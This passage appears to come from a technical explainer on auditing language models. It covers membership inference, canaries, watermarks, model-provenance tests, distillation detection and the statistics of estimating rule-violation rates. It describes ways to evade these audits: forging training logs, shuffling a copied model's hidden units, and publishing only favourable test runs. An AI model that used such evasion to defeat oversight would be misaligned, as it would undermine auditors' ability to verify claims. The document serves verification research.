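4. Outsiders cannot produce that sample for a commercial model, because they do not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and training even one more model would cost too much.
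5. The substitutes that researchers use for such models do not measure the same probability.

Most of the dispute is about the substitutes. A common one is to run the test on texts the developer cannot have used, such as articles published after it collected its data, and count the false accusations. This tests one model on many texts, whereas the false-alarm rate is defined for one text across many possible models. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all models happen to have a very low loss without being trained on it. A test could make no false accusations on a thousand newer articles and still have a 50% chance of making one on this text.

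Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed a test that needs only the text a model generates. It gives the model the start of a document, collects several continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real one. The AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.64, but the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were from after 2023. Newer articles differ from older ones in topics and wording, so some of that modest success may come from the difference in dates, a weakness that Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge.

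A verifier can reduce this problem by comparing texts from just before and just after the developer's cutoff date. But the result then covers only texts from those few weeks, and the developer may have last collected text from the website in question a year before the cutoff.

An author could instead compare a model's loss on a published article with its loss on unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished, which can lower its loss in any model. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" had been equally likely. A model not trained on the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could exploit this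 problem by planting other texts on the web that cause a membership test to indicate falsely that an honest developer trained on the author's work.

### Replies to the argument

The fourth premise fails when the developer publishes its data and code, or when a regulator can order more training runs. Banaei and colleagues tested how good the comparison model has to be in those cases. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs a verifier needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer trained on a whole collection, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

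| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | – |
| Checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same data and order, without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Retraining with a different order works almost as well as an exact replica. Thirteen pairs are enough for a collection because the small effects add up while the differences between documents average out.

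The pairs matter as much as the comparison model. After the extra training, even scientific papers that had not been inserted became about 4.3% more probable per token, because the model had been trained on other scientific papers. Insertion itself added only 2.3% for such papers. A verifier without matched non-members could therefore falsely accuse a developer who had used only similar texts, and a larger collection would make the accusation look more certain.

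Dataset inference applies the same idea without a comparison model. It combines several loss-based scores and tests whether they differ between the suspect texts and a set of similar texts that the developer cannot have used. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and ran the test on others it had not seen. The test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on these unseen posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less, because different posts have different topics and the test counted this difference as evidence of training.

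The proposed remedy is to train a text generator on the suspect texts and use it to produce the comparison set. One classifier then classifies passages as real or generated from their wording alone, while another also uses the disputed model's loss scores. The scores count as evidence only if they improve the classification.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both methods on collections the size of a typical benchmark. In 32 tests on Pythia models, ordinary dataset inference was right 28 times when it had unseen texts from the same source as the suspect ones. The version with generated texts was right only 12 times, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. Across 335 tests of these two methods and a third on 25 models, 201 verdicts were correct. Ordinary dataset inference again raised false alarms when the comparison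 texts differed from the suspect ones.

Another reply is to limit the share of accusations that are false, as Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) do in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. Banaei and colleagues tried a standard procedure of this type with a 5% limit. With one threshold for all sources, the basic test identified no members, even when half of the candidates were members. The procedure also needs suitable non-members for calibration, so it does not avoid the dispute about substitutes.

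Careful editing does not produce suitable non-members either. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from famous novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym. A model preferred the original in more than 90% of pairs. But the preference was about as strong for sentences that appeared once in the training data as for those that appeared a hundred times, so it reflected the novelist's choice of words rather than memory. To rule out this explanation, the verifier has to choose at random which version to publish.

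### Planting a random canary

A verifier who prepares before publication can know the false-alarm rate exactly. It writes down N equivalent texts, such as random strings of the same length, then picks one at random and hides it in a web page as a "canary". After the model is released, the verifier ranks all N texts by the model's loss on each.

If the developer did not train on the canary, it ranks first with probability 1/N and in the top k with probability at most k/N. This is because, for any given model, at most k of the strings can be in the top k, and the draw was equally likely to pick each of the N. The model may happen to rank one string unusually high, but the draw is unlikely to have picked that string. The verifier does not need to train another model or know anything about the training data.

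If the canary is a random nine-digit number, N is a billion. The verifier can compare the canary with 999 other numbers drawn at random instead of ranking all billion. An unused canary has about a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first in that comparison.

This guarantee has three conditions:

- The draw must be random, and the verifier must fix the list before seeing the model. Otherwise it could fill the list with strings that the model finds implausible. A commitment to the list prevents this.
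- The choice of canary must not influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless string in a page's hidden code probably meets this condition, because nobody will quote it.
- The other strings must stay out of the training data. If the developer obtained them too, the test would probably miss that it had used the canary.

The calculation does not limit the miss rate. A filter may remove the canary, or the canary may appear too rarely for the model to memorize it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, therefore propose adding the same random string to many documents. In their experiments on small models, the evidence grew stronger as the number of documents rose to about 200, but little stronger beyond that. Longer strings also helped, because chance affects their average loss less. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176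 billion parameters, using cryptographic hashes that were already in its training data, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

### Twenty coin flips

An author who does not want to hide random strings in their work could instead write two versions of each of 20 documents, flip a coin to choose which version of each to publish, and keep the other private. Later they would check which version of each the model assigns a higher probability.

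If the developer did not use the documents, each comparison favours the published version with probability 1/2. This holds even if the model always prefers the more elegant version, because the coin was equally likely to choose either. The chance that the model prefers the published version all 20 times is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

However, requiring the model to prefer all 20 published versions would miss most cases in which the collection was used. If training makes the model prefer the published version 85% of the time, it will prefer all 20 with a probability of only 4%. The author can choose a lower threshold in advance. A model that was not trained on the collection will prefer 15 or more published versions with a probability of 2.1%, while the trained model in this example will do so 93% of the time. The coin flips must be independent, and the published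 versions must not influence other texts that the developer uses.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses more information by measuring how much more probability the model assigns to the published version of a document than to unpublished versions. A language model first rewrites each document several times, and the document's author publishes one rewrite and keeps the others private. The published version has to be a rewrite too, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human text, even when they weren't trained on it.

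They tested this by further training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens, which included rewritten questions from four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The p-values ranged from 7 in 10,000 to 7 in a million, while ordinary membership tests on single questions did no better than chance. The method also raised no false alarms on unseen questions from the same benchmarks.

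### Watermarks, benchmark order and verbatim copies

The rewrites in *STAMP* carry a watermark, which makes them easier to detect. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position, and the rewriting model is slightly biased towards green ones. Different keys give the versions different statistical patterns.

Watermarks also allow a test that needs only the suspect model's text. A model trained on enough watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens, so the verifier can count the green tokens in the model's answers. If half the vocabulary is green at each position, 1,000 independent tokens should contain about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 580 would be very hard to explain by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this trace with high confidence when 5% of the training text was watermarked. That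 is far more than one author could normally supply, though it may be realistic for a fine-tuning dataset.

Some benchmarks already contain a suitable random choice, the order of their questions. If the publisher shuffled the questions before release, a model that never saw the file is no more likely to favor the published order than any other. In a test proposed by Oren and colleagues in 2023, the verifier measures the probability the model assigns to the whole list in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model never saw the file, the published order has a 1/100 chance of being the most probable.

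The test fails if the publisher sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because a model may prefer that order even if it never trained on the benchmark. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the test can also miss real contamination, because it depends on the model having read large parts of the benchmark in one stretch of text. A developer who shuffled the questions before training on them would pass.

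Verbatim extraction needs no preparation at all. The verifier gives the model a short prompt, and it continues with a long passage from the disputed work. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as at most about

(number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations),

on the simplifying assumption that all those continuations are equally likely. If a verifier tries 1,000 prompts and there are 10^30 plausible ways to continue, the chance of a false match is about 10^−27. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but for several sentences of distinctive prose the number is enormous. It is small for a proverb, or when the prompt already contains the answer.

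Extracting a passage from a model is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. It does not show which copy the developer used, since the passage may have come from a quotation in another document. Extraction works only for texts that the model has memorised, and Wei and colleagues note that models cannot reproduce most of their training texts exactly.

### How many statistics reveal one member

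Membership inference has a mathematical theory that predates language models. It covers cases where the owner of a dataset about people, such as patients in a genetic study, publishes only averages. The theory addresses how many averages a verifier needs to tell whether a given person was in the dataset.

Suppose the dataset contains m people, and each has n independent traits that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The owner publishes the exact average aⱼ of each trait. The verifier knows one person's traits xⱼ and computes the score

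S = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₙaₙ.

For an outsider, S averages zero with a standard deviation of √(n/m). For a member, each average includes that person's own trait divided by m, which adds n/m to the expected score. The gap between members and outsiders is therefore √(n/m) standard deviations. For false-alarm and miss rates of 5% each it has to be about 3.29, as in the dilution calculation, so

n ≈ 10.8 m.

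About 10,800 exact averages are enough to trace a member of a dataset of 1,000 people.

An owner might distort the averages to protect its members. If everybody knew that each trait averages zero in the population, the owner could publish a list of zeros, which would be accurate to within about 1/√m and reveal nothing. The theorems on distorted statistics therefore assume that the population averages vary from trait to trait and that the owner does not know them, so it has to use the data to give accurate answers.

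*Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2014) bases its proof on a method for catching film pirates. A distributor hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Pirates can combine their copies, but any mark that all their copies share will also be in the combined copy. If the patterns are well designed and roughly m² marks long, the distributor can identify at least one of m pirates and will almost never accuse an innocent customer.

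In the proof, each person's traits correspond to one pirate's copy, and the published averages correspond to the combined copy. If every member has +1 for a trait, any reasonably accurate average must be close to +1. So for a group of m people, about m² averages, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to trace some member, even if each average is off by a small constant amount. For 1,000 people, that is on the order of a million averages.

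Bun and colleagues' proof uses specially designed data. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, extended the result to a broad range of natural distributions. If the typical error is γ, between 1/√m and a small constant, the number of averages needed is on the order of

n ≈ γ²m²,

multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/α. The reason is that accurate averages must contain a certain total amount of information about the members, which adds about n/m to a typical member's score. An outsider's score fluctuates by about γ√n, and n/m exceeds this once n is greater than γ²m². When γ is 1/√m, the formula gives n ≈ m, in line with the exact case.

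For this attack, the verifier needs the person's traits and data from other people in the same population. Data from one other person is enough if the verifier has about m² averages, but with the smaller number of averages it needs a larger sample of people. The traits must also be independent. If the averages are distorted, the theorem guarantees only that the verifier can trace some members, not that it can trace a given person.

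These bounds don't apply directly to a language model, which does not publish averages of independent traits, but they give a sense of scale. Tracing one document among a billion would take about 11 billion averages, even if they were exact. If the document appears c times, its contribution to the score is c times as large, and the number of averages needed falls by a factor of about c², as long as c is much smaller than √m. Banaei and colleagues similarly found that, in a real model, the effect on the loss grew in proportion to the number of copies, from one to 32. This is a good reason to plant the same canary in many documents.

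### Why weights cannot prove that a text was left out

A canary that ranks first is evidence that the developer trained on it, but a rank in the middle does little to show that the developer left it out, because tests miss most texts that appear only once in the training data. Even a more sensitive test could not prove that the canary was left out, because different data can produce the same weights.

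*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains why a model's final weights can't prove whether a particular text was in its training data. Each training step uses only the average gradient of a small batch of examples. In a model with a single weight, a batch with gradients 1 and 3 has the same average as a batch with gradients 2 and 2, so both change the weight by the same amount. A developer could replace every batch in its training log that contains a disputed text with another batch that has nearly the same average gradient. The forged log would lead to the same final weights without mentioning the text.

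Thudi and colleagues wrote about unlearning, in which a developer claims to have removed a person's data from a model. They concluded that such a claim makes sense only as a statement about the procedure the developer followed, so an auditor would have to check that procedure and could not rely on the weights alone.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a model's owner could use a forged training log to deny having trained on a particular image. For models trained on two standard image collections, the method produced a log without the disputed image for at least 98.8% of handwritten digits and 87.8% of small photographs. It failed for unusual images because no combination of other images had a similar effect on training.

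Whether such a log would fool a careful verifier depends on how much numerical error the verifier accepts. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a disagreement over this. The forgers had argued that their small errors looked like ordinary hardware noise. Baluta and colleagues replied that a verifier should accept no error, because floating-point calculations are repeatable. They also proved that the existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match.

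Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the verifier lacks the original hardware and software. They measured the noise between honest repetitions and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance from such measurements would catch those forgeries. For exact forgeries, they found that infinitely many batches may share a gradient if the examples can contain any numbers. Finding such a batch made of valid images is much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible.

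Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacements are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of data points that imitate a given gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance as the tolerance is reduced. Under certain conditions, it shrinks much faster for data with many dimensions. A randomly drawn example will therefore almost never work. Dixit and colleagues accept that forgers can construct replacements instead, but argue that these would look so unusual that statistical tests on the reported data could expose them.

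This evidence makes forging a training log look harder than it did in 2021, but it doesn't apply when a developer hands over only the finished weights, because the verifier then has no batches to check. Even a cryptographic proof that every reported step is correct does not rule out forgery if the developer can choose the batches, so *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of choosing forged ones. To show that it left a text out, a developer needs the kind of check described in the previous section, with the data and their order fixed before training.

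## Testing whether one model was derived from another

A company that says it trained a model from scratch may have downloaded another developer's weights, trained them a little further and released the result under its own name. The original's licence may forbid this, and flaws in the original may persist in the copy. Comparing file hashes cannot detect this copying, because any further training changes the hash.

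The canary test in the previous section has a known false-alarm rate because the verifier makes a random choice before the developer trains the model. Developers also make random choices during training, including the starting weights and usually the order of the data. A model built from the trained weights retains traces of those choices.

### Shuffling the hidden units

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) try to reject the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent. This hypothesis holds if each model started from its own random weights, even if both then learned from the same data.

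Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the function the model computes. Developers draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, so all orders are equally likely before training. The usual training algorithms also treat all units alike, so shuffling the units before training gives the same model as shuffling them afterward. All orders are therefore still equally likely after training, and a second model trained independently contains no information about the order of the first model's units.

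A fine-tuned copy does contain that information, because each unit stays close to its original. Suppose three units have the weights 2, 5 and 9, and further training moves them to 2.1, 4.8 and 9.3. The squared differences add up to 0.14. If we swap the first two units of the original, the total jumps to 16.34. The test works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights, position by position.
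2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random and measure the distance again. Do this 99 times.
3. Rank the original distance among all 100, starting from the smallest. The p-value is this rank divided by 100.

If the models are independent, the original order is another random order, so it comes first with probability 1/100. That is also the smallest p-value the test can give. A p-value of one in a million would require 999,999 shuffles.

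A faster version avoids the shuffling. It pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then checks whether paired units tend to sit at the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing is random, so a standard formula gives the p-value. The verifier can then combine the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 dependent pairs had the lowest p-value possible with 99 shuffles, and the faster tests gave p-values too small for the software to represent (below about 10^−308). One of the fine-tuned models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2. The faster test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

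The p-value is valid whatever the second model's developer did, so a developer can test a rival's model without trusting the rival. Its validity does depend on how the first model was trained. For example, using a different learning rate for each position would break the symmetry between units that the p-value relies on.

### When the other party has shuffled first

A dishonest developer can defeat both versions by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its hidden units. This makes the copy look independent without reducing its performance.

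Zhu and colleagues built a robust test that aligns the two models' hidden units before comparing them. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies the two results. The verifier runs both models on the same text and pairs their units by the gate values, then pairs them again by the up values. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both pairings recover the same shuffle. The test measures how well the two pairings agree.

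The robust test no longer has an exact p-value, because nobody has proved that the two pairings are unrelated when the models are independent. A score of 10^−60 therefore can't be read as a one in 10^60 chance of error. The test's scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, while every dependent pair scored near zero. But by the detection bound, 141 pairs without a false alarm only support an upper limit of about 2% on the false-alarm rate, and even that limit assumes that pairs sharing a model count as separate evidence.

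Zhu and colleagues also checked whether retraining would fool the test. They retrained each of the 32 layers of this type in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, from new random weights, one at a time. The test still linked every retrained layer to Llama 2. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the alignment step by multiplying each layer's outgoing weights by its incoming weights. Each entry in the product is a sum over the hidden units, so the order of the units does not matter. The verifier removes from both models' products a component that independently trained networks also have, then compares the remainders. The models count as related if they are more similar than the first model is to any of n independent models. The false-alarm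 rate is at most 1/(n + 1), provided that a suspect not derived from the first model is interchangeable with those n models. A 5% rate requires 19 independently trained models, which may be hard to find for a large architecture.

### Agreement between answers

A verifier who can only query the suspect model cannot use the shuffling argument. All 99 shuffled copies would give the same answers as the original, and there is no other set of equally likely outputs to compare with.

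High similarity doesn't prove derivation either, because models trained on the same data also resemble each other. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the 20 tokens that models ranked highest after each of 250 prompts. The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data and 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use unrelated models to judge how much agreement between two models is suspicious. The verifier sends random, hard-to-complete prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and the unrelated models, which serve as controls, and records each model's most probable next token. The candidate counts as the parent if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every control, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

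The experiments used two collections of models from Hugging Face. The verifier had to pick a model's parent from all the pre-trained models in the collection, without a suspected parent to start from. Precision is the share of accusations that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test detected.

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall |
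|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts made the accusations slightly less reliable. If the suspect agrees with the candidate 52% of the time and with the closest control 50% of the time, the gap is less than one standard error with 1,000 prompts but almost three with 10,000. The larger sample shows that the gap is real, but similar training data, rather than derivation, may have caused it.

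The 5% significance level accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. The test also assumes that derived models stay similar to their parents and that the controls show how similar unrelated models can be. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a pair that violates the second assumption. Two Pythia models trained separately on versions of the same dataset agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned copy on 77%. The test would have declared the separately trained pair related, with a p-value of about 10^−5.

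Such errors may be rare in ordinary use. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on 160 derived models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. Their reported precision and recall correspond to 146 correct detections and one false alarm. But neither evaluation included a developer who altered the suspect model's answers to avoid detection.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues recover exact p-values by using the other random choice, the order of the training data. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and fine-tuned copies retain some of this pattern. The original developer takes a random sample of its training passages, measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each, and calculates the correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the training order.

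If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is independent of the training run, every order was equally likely, so the correlation should differ from zero only by chance. This holds even if the suspect model was trained on the same texts in its own order.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With n passages, a correlation of r is about r√n standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore one standard deviation from zero with 10,000 passages, which could easily be chance, and ten with a million, which is strong evidence. Subtracting an independent reference model's log-probabilities corrects for how predictable each passage is and reduces the number of passages needed about tenfold.

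Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned models, using 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for those based on Pythia and at least a million for those based on OLMo. The p-value was at most 10^−8 for 25 of the 29 Pythia models and below 10^−4 for all 12 OLMo models. The four exceptions were all small, and three had become much worse than their parents at predicting the original training data. A widely used Pythia model also appears to be mislabelled. It is documented as trained on the version of the dataset without duplicates, but it matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10^−60.

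The verifier can run the test through an API that returns only text, using sampled tokens to estimate the probabilities roughly. With one sampled token for each of three million passages, the p-value for an OLMo model was 1.6 × 10^−4. At May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a test of 64 million tokens would cost about $179.

Outsiders need the developer's records to run this test, and they need to know the records are genuine. A dishonest accuser could measure the suspect model's probabilities and then invent a training order to match. Publishing a commitment to the order before the suspect model's release would prevent this. A developer that wants to keep most of its data private could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

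### What a rejection means

Rejecting independence in the shuffling test shows that two models share some ancestry. The suspect model may descend from the accuser's model, the accuser's model may descend from the suspect model, or both may descend from a third model.

A third related model can help show which of two models is the parent. When two developers fine-tune the same parent on different tasks, they usually change its weights in almost unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to the two children have a cosine near 0. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child have a cosine of about 0.71 if both updates are equally large. Li and colleagues therefore choose the model with the lower cosine as the parent. This rule was right for 95.3% of parent–child pairs among 176 models, judged by the family relations that developers had declared on Hugging Face.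 It can fail when two children changed in similar ways.

The training-order test gives better evidence of which model came from the other, because a model completed before the developer shuffled its data cannot have been influenced by that shuffle. But a positive result does not always mean that the suspect model inherited weights. The Pythia models of different sizes were trained separately on the same data in the same order, and the test links each of them to that order. If a developer publishes its training order, someone else can use it to train a separate model.

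None of these tests establishes wrongdoing, because a licensed copy and an unlicensed one give the same p-value. Whether a licence allows a particular use is a legal question.

A high p-value is not evidence that a developer trained from scratch. One of the exceptions in Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiment, a finance model publicly known to be built on Pythia, had a p-value of 0.64. The p-value may also be high because the developer shuffled the units or the sample was too small. To prove it started from random weights, a developer needs a training transcript that a verifier can check.

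### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". The student can learn many of the teacher's abilities without receiving any of its weights. The shuffling test treats a student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher, and Thakur and Khoury's score for such students was near zero. Both results are correct, but they do not help a company enforce terms of service that forbid training on its model's answers.

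Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

gain = (earlier version's loss on the teacher's answers) − (student's loss on the same answers).

If the student's loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 on one candidate's answers and from 1.1 to 1.0 on another's, the first candidate is more likely to be the teacher. The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers trained, and the right one out of ten for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without the earlier version's loss for comparison, the student's loss never identified two of the three teachers used in the first experiment.

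Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. The method was right for 13 of the 19 students, and it never wrongly identified another model as the teacher when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. But they had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers. When they set it without the teacher in question, the method wrongly identified another model in 5 of 19 cases. A real auditor may also face a student with several teachers, or teachers that learned from each other.

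The method also requires access to the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method no longer identified the right teacher for any of the seven public models. This seriously limits its use when companies hide their models' reasoning, although those companies could run the test themselves on their own records.

A developer can watermark its model's text to help detect later distillation. In an experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), student models trained on 40,000 watermarked answers picked up the watermark. The detector flagged about 80% of their texts, compared with about 1.4% of texts from students whose teacher had no watermark.

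## Estimating how often a model breaks a rule

A verifier can know exactly which weights a provider serves and where they came from without knowing how the model behaves. For example, a developer might claim that its model reveals personal addresses in fewer than one in N requests. To test this, the verifier randomly samples requests from the traffic the claim covers, runs the model on them and counts the violations. The calculations below assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use.

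### Exact confidence limits

Suppose the verifier finds k violations in n independent requests. The exact 95% upper limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the violation rate ε at which a sample of this size would contain k or fewer violations only 5% of the time:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n − i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n. If k is 0, the equation becomes (1 − ε)^n = 0.05, which is the detection bound again, and the limit is about 3/n.

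| Violations found | Upper limit after 10,000 requests | Requests needed to support "fewer than one in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.047% | about 4,700 |
| 3 | 0.078% | about 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.170% | about 17,000 |

A model that never breaks a rule in 10,000 tests may still break it in 0.03% of requests. If the provider handles a billion requests, that is 300,000 violations.

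The 95% means that if verifiers use this method on many models, the limit will fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular model's rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

Small tests can often reject a developer's claim even when it is true. Suppose a developer claims fewer than one violation in 1,000 requests and the true rate is half that. If the test allows no violations in 2,995 requests, the model has only a 22% chance of passing. A test that allows ten violations in 17,000 requests gives the same confidence, and the model would pass about 77% of the time.

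### How the count can mislead

The formula requires independent requests, and paraphrases of one prompt are not independent. Suppose a verifier draws 100 requests from real traffic, has a language model rephrase each one 100 times, and finds no violations among the 10,000 prompts. If rephrasing a request never changes whether the model breaks the rule, the verifier has only 100 independent observations, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

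If the wording matters somewhat, the limit lies in between. Let m be the number of paraphrases per request and ρ the correlation between the results of two paraphrases of the same request. Then n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 prompts are worth about 920, and the limit is roughly 0.33%. A sample without violations provides no way to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count only the original requests. Drawing all 10,000 requests separately from a large log avoids the problem.

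People can't read millions of answers, so verifiers often use another model as a grader. Let s be the share of real violations that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is then g = sε + f(1 − ε), so the correction that IRIS uses to estimate dilution applies here too:

ε = (g − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the true violation rate is 0.01%, and the grader catches 90% of violations but also flags 0.1% of harmless answers. In a million answers, the grader flags 90 of the 100 violations and about 1,000 harmless answers. The uncorrected rate is therefore 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are wrong. Correcting for the grader's error rates gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%.

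This works only if the verifier knows f very precisely. If f is really 0.11% and the verifier believes it is 0.1%, the corrected rate is 0.021%, twice the true value. Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 answers known to be harmless. Having people read the 1,090 flagged answers is usually easier. This removes the false alarms, but the verifier still has to divide the confirmed rate by s to account for violations the grader missed.

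A developer can also choose which result to publish. If the true rate is 0.03%, a test of 10,000 requests has a 5% chance of finding no violations. A developer who runs ten such tests on different sets of requests has a 40% chance that at least one finds none. If the developer publishes only the best of the ten results, and it shows no violations, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is 0.053% instead of 0.03%. It is better to pool all ten tests, or to commit to one set before running it. The same problem arises if a developer trains the model to avoid the violations found and then repeats the test on the same requests.

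### Software that must almost never fail

Decades ago, engineers of safety-critical software faced the problem of testing for very low failure rates. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could demonstrate the reliability that some systems required. They were responding to a requirement of fewer than 10^−9 failures per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

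Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, if all failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a model that has given 10,000 answers without a violation has about an even chance of breaking the rule at least once in the next 10,000. Someone with good reasons to expect a very low rate can be more optimistic, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

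In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered whether engineers could avoid such long tests by combining several programs. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs would fail together once in 10 billion runs if their failures were independent. But programs written for the same task tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two programs fail independently would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. The same objection applies when a developer multiplies a model's violation rate by the miss rate of the filter that screens its answers.

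According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software but includes the caveat that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars are a well-documented attempt to measure a rare failure by counting. In the United States, 1.09 people died in road crashes per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

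Stronger claims take many more miles of driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was safer.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost the distance in RAND's calculation, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. RAND's calculation ignores fault, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven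 far enough to compare deaths.

It can compare injuries, because they are much more common:

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Expected over 271.3 million miles at the human rate | Waymo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 |
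| Death (US average, 2013) | 0.011 | – | about 3 | – |

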